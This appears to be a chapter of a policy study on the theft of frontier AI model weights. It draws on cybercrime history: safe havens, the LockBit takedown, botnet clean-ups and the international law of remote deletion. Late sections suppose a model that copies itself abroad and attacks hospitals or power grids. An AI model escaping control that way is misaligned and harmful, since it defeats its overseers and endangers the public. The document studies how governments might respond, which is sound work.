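A cybercrime safe haven is a country from which people can attack foreign victims with little risk of arrest or of losing their servers. Russia is the standard example. Its constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, and Chinese law does the same. Germany and France also refuse to extradite their own nationals to the United States, but that doesn't make them havens because they can prosecute those people at home. Under the Budapest Convention, a country that refuses extradition because of the suspect's nationality must give the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks.

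A haven's authorities rarely bring such cases as long as the victims are foreign, and the criminals take care to avoid domestic victims. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them, and many kinds shut down on computers whose language is set to Russian. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) describes leaked chats in which a gang called Yanluowang planned attacks on critical infrastructure but excluded targets in the former Soviet Union.

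Criminals also need servers that stay online after victims complain, and "bulletproof" hosting companies provide them. The Record reports that these companies don't respond to victims' complaints or legal filings, and the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* adds that they often ignore police requests. Such a company would ignore a letter from a developer, even one with a hash and a fingerprint attached.

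Some governments go further and use the criminals. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing hackers who broke into Yahoo. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, had escaped to Russia after an arrest in Europe in 2013. Prosecutors said the officers used him instead of detaining him, and that he also made money from the stolen accounts. A broker with a stolen model could get the same protection by giving the local security service a copy.

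### Unable, unwilling or involved

Countries become safe havens for hackers for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what outsiders can do about it. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread from Manila to millions of computers. Investigators soon had a suspect, a former student named Onel de Guzman, but Philippine prosecutors dropped the case that August because the country had no law against what he had done when he did it. When a government is willing to act but unable to, as the Philippines was, foreign governments can help with model legislation, training and forensic experts.

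Russia was unwilling to help in the case of Roman Seleznev, who stole and sold payment-card numbers. The Spokesman-Review's *Russian hacker convicted in Seattle was part of historic prisoner swap* quotes prosecutors as saying he had operated there for more than seven years without interference. In May 2009 American agents took their evidence against him to the FSB in Moscow. About a month later he announced on criminal forums that he was going out of business, then returned under new names. The Americans had probably alerted him by asking his government for help.

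A government that has been unwilling to act against cybercriminals can change course if it gets enough in return. In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil ransomware gang, saying it had acted at US request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and its cooperation with the United States over ransomware soon stopped.

North Korea sponsors cybercrime, so foreign governments can't expect it to arrest people for thefts it ordered. The FBI blames its hackers for stealing $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that the regime relies on such thefts to fund its weapons programme.

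Governments seldom admit that they are unwilling to pursue cybercriminals, but how they treat suspects who cause trouble at home can show what they are able to do. Russian police arrested the two founders of the hosting company Aeza in April 2025 over a drug market that used its servers, so they plainly had the skills to investigate a hosting company. If such a country told a developer that it couldn't find a broker's server, the developer would have good reason to doubt it.

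### Waiting for a suspect to travel

Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, was arrested while on holiday in the Maldives in July 2014. Many Russian cybercriminals thought the islands were out of reach of Western police, but US officials had negotiated a secret deal with the Maldivian government (Krebs on Security, 2017). Agents took him to the US territory of Guam and later to Washington state for trial. His laptop contained more than 1.7 million stolen card numbers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cyber-Criminal Sentenced to 27 Years in Prison* put the damage to businesses and banks at over $169 million. He spent about ten years in custody before going home in a 24-person prisoner swap (Krebs on Security, 2024).

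Investigators can also give a suspect a reason to travel. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, wanted GE Aviation's designs for composite jet-engine fan blades and cultivated a GE engineer who had given a talk in Nanjing in 2017. GE and the engineer then cooperated with the FBI. Xu asked the engineer for a list of the files on his work laptop and arranged to meet him in Europe, where Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. That October he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and he returned to China in 2024 in another prisoner exchange.

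Xu's recruiting method would work just as well on an engineer with access to model weights, so his case is the more useful precedent. A developer that reports an approach early can help the FBI lure the recruiter abroad before anything valuable is stolen. If the arrest comes after the theft, investigators may still find a laptop with a copy of the model or learn the names of buyers, but the suspect's colleagues at home keep their copies.

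Arresting a suspect when he travels depends on his not knowing that police are after him, and sanctions or public charges alert him. The five Chinese military officers whom US prosecutors charged in 2014 are still free, and any of them would risk arrest by visiting a country that extradites to the United States. Officials who have identified a broker therefore have to choose between naming him, which scares off customers and banks, and keeping quiet in the hope that he travels somewhere he can be arrested. If he is still selling copies, naming him is probably better, because an arrest can take years. Seleznev was arrested three years after a grand jury indicted him.

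### LockBit after Operation Cronos

LockBit's core group wrote its ransomware and ran a "leak site" for publishing the data of victims who didn't pay. Outside hackers called affiliates broke into companies, copied and encrypted their files, and shared the ransom with the core group. Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates used LockBit's services to build more than 7,000 attacks.

In Operation Cronos, British, American and other police infiltrated LockBit's network and then took it over. On 20 February 2024, the National Crime Agency announced in *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* that police controlled the leak site and the system affiliates used to run attacks, and had the group's source code. They had also taken down 28 servers belonging to affiliates, frozen more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained over 1,000 decryption keys.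 Police in Poland and Ukraine made two arrests. Affiliates who tried to log in saw a message that police had their details.

DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down* reports that LockBit had a new site within days. But its business had suffered badly. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that by May, active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and average monthly attacks in Britain were down 73%. The group was padding its new site with old victims and with attacks that used other gangs' software. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that the group's revenue fell by almost 80%.

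Police also identified LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He was still at large when the group released version 5.0 of its software in September 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*.

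LockBit listed 163 victims in the first three months of 2026, the fourth most of any group counted in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). That was just under 8% of all listed victims, compared with 20–30% before Cronos. The American share of its victims had fallen from over half to about a fifth. Check Point Research suspects that LockBit was avoiding the countries that pursue it hardest, though new affiliates with other targets could also explain the change. The revival may already be fading, since Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* counted only 15 new victims in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. All these counts rely on LockBit's own claims, and it has lied about its victims before.

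Operation Cronos suppressed LockBit, the world's biggest ransomware gang, for about a year and a half without catching its leader. Seizing LockBit's servers mattered less than making affiliates afraid to work with it, because it could rent new servers in days but needed much longer to find new affiliates.

### How quickly others recover

LockBit's slow recovery was unusual. The European-led Operation Endgame targets programs that criminals use to get into computers before installing ransomware. Its first phase, in May 2024, took down more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains and led to four arrests (Fortune, 2024). Bumblebee, one of the targeted programs, was apparently in use again four months later (heise online, *After Operation Endgame*). A second phase, in May 2025, took down about 300 servers and 650 domains (Help Net Security, *DanaBot botnet disrupted, QakBot leader indicted*). DanaBot,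 a target of that phase, returned after six months with control servers hidden on the Tor anonymity network (ThaiCERT, *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation*, 2025).

The police also raided repeatedly, which makes sense if each raid disrupts the criminals for only a few months. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, reported that a phase in November 2025 took down another 1,025 servers. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports a further 326 servers and 142 domains taken down in June 2026.

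The quickest recoveries on record are those of "booters", websites that charge a few dollars to knock another site offline with a flood of traffic. Police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that more than half of the first group returned, after a median of one day, and all of the second group returned, after a median of two. The new domains drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The first round of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but only for about six weeks at most, and the second had almost no effect.

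A site that posted stolen weights could come back after a takedown as fast as a booter, a site that sells denial-of-service attacks. If the takedown reduced the number of visitors, that would help only in the first few days, before too many people had copies.

Meurs and colleagues looked at 29 actions against ransomware groups between 2020 and early 2024. In 12 cases the group had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. Sanctions were especially late, with four out of five coming after the group had stopped or changed its name. Of the 17 actions against groups that were still active, seven led the group to stop and two led it to change its name. In the other eight cases the group kept operating.

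Taking down a group's leak site worked more often than other actions. The group stopped in five of eight such cases, including those where police also made arrests or released decryption tools, compared with two of nine for all other actions. These numbers are too small to prove much. Meurs and colleagues also tested their result against a baseline of zero, which assumes that no group would have stopped by itself. They cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days, so some of the groups that stopped would probably have disappeared anyway.

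A takedown can also make criminals who escape arrest more dangerous. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, and released a tool to unlock its victims' files. The group's administrator responded by encouraging affiliates to attack hospitals, and healthcare became the group's most frequent target. If police seized a broker's server without arresting him, he might post the stolen model publicly out of spite, or because he could no longer sell it.

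### Sanctions on hosting companies

Western governments have begun to sanction bulletproof hosts themselves. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had supplied LockBit. The Moscow Times' *US, UK and Australia Sanction Russian Cyber Firm Zservers Over Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reports that Britain also sanctioned XHost, a UK front company. Zservers kept some of its equipment in Amsterdam, where Dutch police took 127 servers offline the same week. A company based in a haven may put its machines in a law-abiding country for better network connections, and police there can seize them without the haven's cooperation.

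The U.S. Treasury next sanctioned Aeza, a hosting company based in St Petersburg. In its announcement of 1 July 2025, *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, it said that Aeza's customers had included password thieves who targeted American defence and technology companies. Recorded Future (2025) reported that within 24 hours Aeza began moving its American internet addresses to a Serbian company registered hours after the announcement. Two days later a new British company, Hypercore, appeared with links to Aeza's network. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore that November, more than four months after it appeared.

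A host that changes its name still needs a larger network to carry its traffic. About half of Aeza International's address blocks reached the internet through aurologic, a German company. Aurologic took Aeza on after a British-based provider ended Aeza's contract in 2024, and it defended the arrangement as legal in Germany. VSquare reported that the EU had still not sanctioned Aeza after the American and British action, so Aeza could continue operating in Europe. An EU listing would have put pressure on aurologic, the network Aeza depended on most. That pressure might not have lasted long, since another host, Stark Industries, changed its name and moved to a Dutch company nine days after the EU sanctioned it, according to Recorded Future (2025).

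In November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a bulletproof hosting provider run by Alexander Volosovik under the name "Yalishanda". Its service kept running until the following April, when it suddenly failed. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) traces the failure to Volosovik's house arrest, which a Moscow court ordered in a payment fraud case. Russian prosecutors, apparently acting for their own reasons, disrupted the business more than the Western sanctions had.

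Even so, much of Volosovik's network kept working without him. Of the 2,240 customer domains Intel 471 had been following, 1,439 were still active in June 2026, and about 80% of those still used servers that Intel 471 had already linked to him. Some customers had moved to large, legitimate companies such as Cloudflare, where they ran a greater risk of discovery. New hosts, at least one probably a former reseller of his, were advertising to the rest.

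Sanctions on hosts would therefore inconvenience a broker who stored a stolen model with one of them, and might push him towards a company that responds to legal requests. He could still copy the model to another host before the first one lost its connection.

### Paying a thief to delete

Paying a broker to delete a stolen model may not get it deleted. Ransomware gangs have offered victims the same bargain for years. Police rarely get to check whether a gang keeps its word, but during Operation Cronos they found data on LockBit's systems that had been stolen from victims who had paid. The National Crime Agency concluded that LockBit "did not routinely delete stolen data" after payment. According to DAC Beachcroft, some of the data were on LockBit's own servers and some on public file-sharing sites.

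LockBit had a commercial reason to be honest, since future victims would pay only if they trusted it. That reason is much weaker for deletion than for decryption, because a victim can test a decryption key in minutes but can never verify that a copy has been deleted. Check Point Research notes that large gangs invest in working decryption tools because their income depends on victims expecting them to work. A broker with a single model to sell has even less reason than these gangs to delete his copy, because he has no future victims to reassure.

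Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, paid ALPHV about $22 million in bitcoin after an attack in February 2024. ALPHV's administrators then put up a fake police notice and disappeared without paying a share to the affiliate behind the attack, who said he still had the data. In April another gang, RansomHub, began demanding a second payment and published samples of the files. The breach affected about 190 million people. Even if ALPHV's leaders had meant to keep their promise, paying them could not have secured the data, because they didn't control every copy.

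PowerSchool, an American company that makes software for school records, paid a ransom after a hacker stole data on millions of pupils and teachers in December 2024, and received a video that appeared to show the files being deleted. In May 2025 someone began using the same data to threaten individual school districts. A Massachusetts college student pleaded guilty to the original attack and was sentenced to four years in prison, but his arrest left it unclear how many other people had the files.

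Paying a ransom may not keep the theft quiet. The researcher Max Smeets used LockBit data seized by police to compare press coverage of 100 companies that paid with coverage of 100 that refused. Those that paid were more likely to appear in the news, according to Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*.

A developer could try to improve the bargain by paying the broker in instalments for as long as the model stayed off the internet. This would give the broker a reason not to publish the weights while they were still valuable. The developer could check whether they had been published, but not whether the broker was also selling copies privately. Even if the arrangement worked, it would only contain the model, and the payments might be illegal if the broker or his employer was under sanctions.

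### Why stolen cryptocurrency is different

Police have had far more success with stolen cryptocurrency, even though it is also only data. A bitcoin is an entry in a public ledger, assigned to an address. Anyone with the address's secret key can transfer the coin, but the network rejects a second attempt to spend it from that address. If the police and the thief both have the key, whoever uses it first gets the money. Once police have moved the coins to their own address, the thief can't recover them with copies of the old key.

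Hackers took 119,754 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. In February 2022, US agents decrypted a file in a suspect's online storage account, found the keys inside and seized more than 94,000 of the coins, or about 79%. The seizure deprived the thief of those coins, but seizing a file of stolen model weights would remove only that copy and leave the thief with any others.

Other cryptocurrencies are even easier to stop, because the issuing company can freeze them at any address. Exchanges can also freeze customers' deposits. After the Binance theft, several platforms froze $2.7 billion of the $6.3 billion stolen. Greig reports that by 12 November the Justice Department had court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it. North Korea wouldn't have answered a request for assistance, but the money had to pass through companies in countries that would, whereas a copy of a weights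 file can move without any company's approval.

The recovery rate depends heavily on speed. North Korean hackers stole about $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and two months later Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% had been frozen. Much of the Binance money is also still moving through services that hide its origin.

A victim of cryptocurrency theft can also replace what was stolen without catching the thief. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance had replaced all the stolen assets by the day the FBI announced the seizure. This was possible because bitcoins are interchangeable, but a developer whose model weights are stolen can't buy back exclusive access to them.

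If a broker sells a stolen model for cryptocurrency, investigators may be able to trace the payments to the broker, and from there to the suppliers or buyers. They could then find out who has copies, even though the copies leave no trace on any ledger.

### A broker's shop and a state's laboratory

The record on cybercrime is most encouraging for the broker version of the test case, because a broker depends on customers, payments and servers, as LockBit did. He may be easier to disrupt than LockBit, because a buyer sending millions of dollars to a stranger for a file has to trust him a great deal, and police are good at undermining that trust. During the booter campaign, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters and then revealed them, so that customers could not be sure who ran any given site. Vu and colleagues found that the campaign made users feel less safe and led some operators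 to leave the market. If police staged and publicised a fake sale of a "stolen" frontier model, they might deter many buyers.

LockBit had to keep attacking new victims to earn money, so every month of disruption prevented some harm, but a broker of stolen weights may need only one sale. If police shut him down after three sales, the three buyers still have complete, working models, and each can resell them. Similarly, police from 13 countries shut down the ransomware gang Hive in January 2023, but nine months later a new group, Hunters International, had its software. Hive's operators said they had sold it to the group.

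Almost none of these methods can reach a state laboratory that runs a stolen model for its own researchers. It does not advertise or take payments, and it can keep the model on machines with no internet connection. If it uses the model to attack foreign networks, police may find and seize the rented servers it attacks through, but these need not hold the weights. Its staff sometimes travel abroad, as Xu did. Arresting one could reveal what the laboratory has and might discourage colleagues from travelling, but the laboratory could keep running the model.

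## Remote deletion, sabotage and the limits of sovereignty

A government that can't get police to the server could try to delete the weights over the network. This is sometimes technically possible, since a model that answers customers has to run on a connected machine. Whether it is lawful depends on who does it, where the server is and how the host state has behaved, and governments disagree about several of these points.

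### Where police power stops

In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey by the casting vote of the court's president.

The judges in the Lotus case gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, which is why Congress can make it a crime for a foreigner to buy a stolen American trade secret. They were much stricter about enforcement, holding that unless custom or a treaty permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The FBI therefore can't arrest a broker in Moscow or seize his server, even if he has clearly broken American law.

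An agent in Virginia who deletes a file from a server in Russia doesn't enter the country, but the server and its user are both there. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations by an international group of legal experts, discusses a similar case, in which police take over criminals' control servers in another country, without its consent, to gather evidence. This violates that country's sovereignty, because only its own government may enforce the law there.

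A good reason for intervening in another state's territory may not make the intervention lawful. In October 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, and Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths but ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

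### Is every intrusion a violation?

The law is less settled when the intruder is a military or intelligence agency rather than the police. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, Britain's attorney general, said that international law had no specific rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. In the British view, an operation that falls short of force is unlawful only if it is an intervention, meaning coercive interference in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections. On that view, a British agency that quietly deleted a stolen model from a broker's server abroad would probably break no international rule.

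France took the opposite position in 2019. Its armed forces ministry said that a cyberattack by another state on French systems, or one that produced effects on French territory, could violate French sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024 and said that any unauthorised access by one state to another's computer systems is unlawful. The United States has been vaguer. A Pentagon lawyer said in 2020 that his department's view had similarities with Britain's, but in a 2021 statement the United States accepted that some operations below the level of intervention could still break international law.

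Most governments that have published a position agree with France that sovereignty is a rule of international law, though they disagree about how much harm it takes to break it. The Tallinn Manual experts could not agree on whether an operation breaks the rule if it deletes data but leaves the machine working, as deleting stolen weights would.

The United States has deleted files on servers in countries it was not fighting. In November 2016 its Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in Operation Glowing Symphony. The *Washington Post* reported that officials had argued over whether to warn the countries hosting the servers. According to the *New York Times*, the operation seemed successful at first, when battlefield videos disappeared, but officials later found that the group had restored the material or moved it to other servers.

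### The FBI in Chelyabinsk

The best-known police case dates from 2000, when the FBI was investigating Russian hackers who stole card numbers from American companies and then demanded money. Agents set up a fake security firm in Seattle, called Invita, and used a job offer to draw two suspects from Chelyabinsk, Alexey Ivanov and Vasily Gorshkov, to a meeting. Gorshkov told his hosts that the FBI could not get them in Russia, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington. Agents arrested both men at the end of the meeting, on 10 November.

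While demonstrating their skills, the men had logged in to their computers in Russia from a machine that the FBI was monitoring. A few days after the arrests, agents used those login details to copy nearly 250 gigabytes of data, about a quarter the size of the model in the test case. They copied the data without a search warrant, but got one before looking at it.

Gorshkov's lawyer tried to keep the evidence out of court, but Judge John Coughenour refused, as Brunker (2001) reported in *Judge OKs FBI hack of Russian computers*. The judge ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not protect a non-resident's computers in another country, or the data on them until it reached the United States. He also found that the agents could copy the data before getting a warrant because accomplices might otherwise have destroyed it, and that Russian law did not apply to the agents'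 actions.

The copied files contained more than 50,000 card numbers, and Gorshkov got three years in prison. The two lead agents, Marty Prewett and Michael Schuler, received an award from the FBI's director. In August 2002 the Chelyabinsk branch of the FSB opened a criminal case against Schuler for illegally accessing Russian servers. An FSB spokesman quoted in The Moscow Times' *FSB Calls FBI Agent an Illegal Hacker* warned that if courts accepted such evidence, American agencies might use illegal means in other countries too. The Register's *Russians accuse FBI agent of hacking* (2002) cites FSB sources who described the complaint as a way of asserting Russian sovereignty. The United States was never likely to extradite Schuler, so the case probably did little more than keep him from visiting Russia.

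Coughenour ruled on what a jury in Seattle could see. He didn't have to decide whether the United States had wronged Russia, though it probably had under the *Lotus* rule. The agents also left the original files in place. He let them act quickly because an accomplice might have destroyed the files. That reason wouldn't apply to agents who wanted to delete a stolen model, since the developer would welcome its destruction by an accomplice.

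### Warrants for computers in unknown places

American police now have a rule written for remote searches. Federal judges could once issue warrants only for property in their own district, with a few exceptions. In 2013 Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Texas, refused to let agents remotely search a suspected fraudster's computer because nobody knew where it was. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes how the Justice Department then asked for a change to Rule 41, which governs search warrants.

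Since December 2016, the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* have let a judge in any district where part of a crime may have occurred authorise agents to search a computer remotely and "seize or copy" its data. The judge can do this if somebody has used technology to hide where the computer or data is, or if the investigation concerns damaged computers in at least five districts, as in cases of widespread malware. Prosecutors treat deleting malware as a way of seizing it.

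Opponents objected that a single warrant could cover thousands of people whom the police could not describe and had no reason to suspect, and that badly written police software might damage innocent people's computers. The committee that drafted the change left these constitutional questions to the courts.

The rule refers to American districts, and the Justice Department told the drafters in 2013 that it did not purport to authorise searches in foreign countries. But agents who don't know where a computer is can't be sure it is in the United States. Before the change, a judge in Colorado approved a remote search to find someone who was making bomb threats, and the results pointed to Tehran. Ghappour's *Searching Places Unknown* calls such searches a looming flashpoint between criminal procedure and international law.

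A broker who hid his server's location would therefore make an American warrant easier to get. If the server turned out to be in Russia, the warrant might protect the agents and their evidence in a US court, but it wouldn't affect Russia's rights.

A developer that breaks into someone else's computer commits a crime in the United States, even if it deletes only its own stolen file. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have given some victims of hacking a defence against prosecution. The defence excluded destroying data that didn't belong to the victim, which implied that victims could destroy their own. Congress did not pass the bill, and it could not have protected a developer from prosecution in another country if the server was there.

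### Emotet and Qakbot

Police have deleted files from hundreds of thousands of foreign computers, but the files were malware and the computers belonged to its victims. Criminals can control infected computers together as a botnet, in which each machine regularly contacts a control server for instructions or updates. Whoever takes over that server can then send instructions to the infected machines.

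Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install ransomware and other malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, including just over 45,000 in the United States. Foreign police, working with the FBI, gained access to Emotet servers in their own countries and replaced the malware there with a file they had created. Infected computers around the world then downloaded the police file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

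That left the malware harmless but still installed. On 25 April 2021 German police triggered a worldwide uninstall, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of affected computers at roughly a million.

The police forces could say that they had touched only servers in their own countries and that the infected machines had done the rest. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, since German police still decided what software would run on a computer in Brazil. Governments don't appear to have protested, and they had little reason to, because the operation protected their citizens and took nothing of value from anyone except criminals.

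In August 2023 the FBI did much the same to Qakbot, another botnet that ransomware gangs used. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and sent infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" a command to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 computers with infections recorded over about four years, including over 200,000 in the United States, but this count doesn't show how many were cleaned.

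Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) lists infections in 230 countries and territories, but only seven countries took part in the operation. The report describes the deletion as taking place under a US court order. Under Kenyan law, an American court can't authorise a change to a computer in Kenya, so in most of the world the FBI was relying on nobody objecting.

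### Ten countries say yes

The French-led operation against PlugX was more careful about sovereignty. PlugX is spying malware, and hackers working for the Chinese government made a version that spreads through USB drives. It spread so widely that they apparently lost control of it and abandoned a control server. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's IP address. Over six months about 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, and 90,000 to 100,000 still did so each day in spring 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*.

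Sekoia found that the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The company could have sent this command to every infected machine that contacted it, but it was worried about the legal risk. It instead offered what Security Affairs calls a "sovereign disinfection process", in which each country decided what would happen to the machines on its own territory.

The French authorities supervised, and Sekoia built a website where participating governments could log in, see which of their networks were infected and select the ones to clean. When a machine on a selected network next contacted the server, the server sent the deletion command and recorded it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in a clean-up and ten carried one out. The server sent 59,475 commands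 to 5,539 addresses.

The United States used Rule 41 warrants to delete the malware from computers on its own territory. The FBI first tested the commands to confirm that they didn't affect anything else or collect the owners' files. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania then obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the American operation cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks.

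Consent solved the legal problem, because a state can't complain of an operation on its territory that it agreed to, but requiring it limited how many machines could be cleaned. Even if the American machines were additional to the 5,539 addresses, the operation reached only about a tenth of the number that connected each day that spring. This comparison is rough, because several computers can share an address and addresses change. Most of the other governments had no reported objection to a clean-up, but they never approved one, even though it was free and would have removed Chinese spyware from their own networks. A request to delete a valuable model from a local company's server would be much harder to approve.

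### A file that doesn't call home

Police could remove Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX without breaking into each infected computer because the malware was built to take commands from a server. Stolen weights have no control server that police could seize and use to send a delete command. Someone who wants to delete them has to find and get into every machine that holds a copy.

A remote deletion command can miss some copies of malware, even if the malware would execute it. Sekoia warned that its command would not reach computers that were permanently offline, or infected USB drives that were not plugged in at the time. A command would also fail to reach stolen weights stored on an unplugged drive.

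Deleting botnet malware benefited the owners of the infected computers, most of whom didn't know it was there. A broker holding stolen weights knows exactly what he has and will soon notice that it is gone. Deletion also has to be complete to stop him, because he needs only one surviving copy, whereas cleaning 95% of a botnet deprives its operators of most of their business.

Remote deletion therefore has a narrow use. It might work against a thief whose only copy is on a connected server, if agents reach it within hours. Police controlled LockBit's servers in 2024 and could have deleted whatever stolen data they found there, but not any copies that its affiliates kept elsewhere.

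### What the host state owes

If deleting the file does violate the host's sovereignty, international law may still excuse it. The usual guide is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts often rely on them, although they are not a treaty.

The host's failure to act may itself breach international law. In the case of the Albanian mines, the court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers call this due diligence. To show a breach, the United States would have to establish that something happening on the host's territory violated American rights, that the host knew about it, and that the host failed to take steps it could reasonably have taken in response.

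A preservation request with a server address and a fingerprint match would be strong evidence of knowledge. Almost any government could seize one rented server. It is harder to show that activity on the server violates the rights of the United States rather than those of a company. A broker who only stores a stolen file may not be violating US rights, but one whose customers use the model to attack American hospitals from the same server very likely is.

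Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it is. Britain and the United States doubt that enough states have accepted it as law, and a 2015 UN report lists it among voluntary norms. The US position is awkward because the duty would help the United States most in the broker version of the test case.

The duty of due diligence adds nothing when the host state's own intelligence service has the weights, since a state is already responsible for its own actions. After a public leak, most countries would have done nothing wrong, because they could not realistically search every hobbyist's computer. If the model copied itself abroad, the duty might even count against the United States, because another country could ask why American regulators had let a dangerous system leave American territory.

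### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Deleting the weights would qualify only if all of the following were true:

1. The state whose rights the deletion infringes has itself broken an obligation to the United States.
2. The aim is to make that state comply, and not to punish it.
3. The response is proportionate to the injury and involves no use of force.
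4. The United States has first asked the other state to comply, unless the matter is too urgent.

Effects should also be reversible as far as possible, and the countermeasure must end when the other state complies.

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights by hacking an American developer, deleting them can be justified as a countermeasure only if the theft was unlawful, and international law doesn't generally prohibit spying. In the British view of sovereignty, copying the weights over the internet probably broke no rule, so it can't justify countermeasures, but deleting them probably breaks no rule either and needs no justification. In the French view, the theft may have violated American sovereignty. The deletion would then also be a violation, though the theft might excuse it. A government can't easily apply one view to the theft and the other to its response.

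Deletion looks proportionate, because it takes away only what the agency stole. It fits the second condition less well, because it does what the other state ought to have done instead of pressing that state to comply. The United States could instead disrupt another system the agency used and offer to stop once the agency deleted the model. That would be closer to a textbook countermeasure, but nobody could verify the deletion, so nobody would know when the countermeasure had to end.

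A private broker can't be the target of a countermeasure, because he is not a state. The United States would have to argue that the host state had broken its duty of due diligence and that entering the server was a response to that breach, which would require first accepting that the duty exists. Countermeasures are of almost no use against thousands of downloaders in dozens of countries, or against a model that moved itself, because in neither case has the host state necessarily done anything wrong. If a state misread a fingerprint or a login record and deleted files in the wrong country, it would be the only one of the two states to have acted unlawfully.

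### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even when nobody has done anything wrong. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters and began leaking oil. When salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government seems to have protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity.

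A state can plead necessity only if an essential interest faces a grave and imminent peril, the act is the only way to protect that interest, and the act doesn't seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the danger can't use this plea. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that ecological danger excused it from finishing a dam project with Czechoslovakia, because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

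The loss of a developer's commercial lead would not justify remote deletion under the plea of necessity. The case would be stronger if the broker was about to sell the model to a group trying to make a biological weapon, the model was capable enough to help, and the host government was not responding. Even then, the host government would ask how deleting one copy could be the only way to prevent the harm if the broker might have another.

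The United States could answer that bombing the *Torrey Canyon* did nothing about the oil already in the sea. This is a fair legal point, but burning half the oil removes half the pollution, while deleting half the copies of the weights may not reduce the danger at all. The argument fails after a public leak, and otherwise holds only if intelligence shows that the targeted server has the only copy or that the buyer is waiting to get the weights from it.

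An intelligence service's computers are almost certainly an essential interest of the state that owns them, so necessity is difficult to plead in that version too. The plea fits best when the model has moved itself, particularly if it is attacking hospitals or power grids and there is no time to find out who is responsible for the server. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects that dealing with a system that has established itself around the world would require either coordination or unilateral violations of other countries' sovereignty. It would still be sensible to ask first, because a government that learns an uncontrolled model is running on a local company's machines has every reason to consent, and with its consent the intervening state would not need to plead necessity.

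### Sabotage as a deterrent

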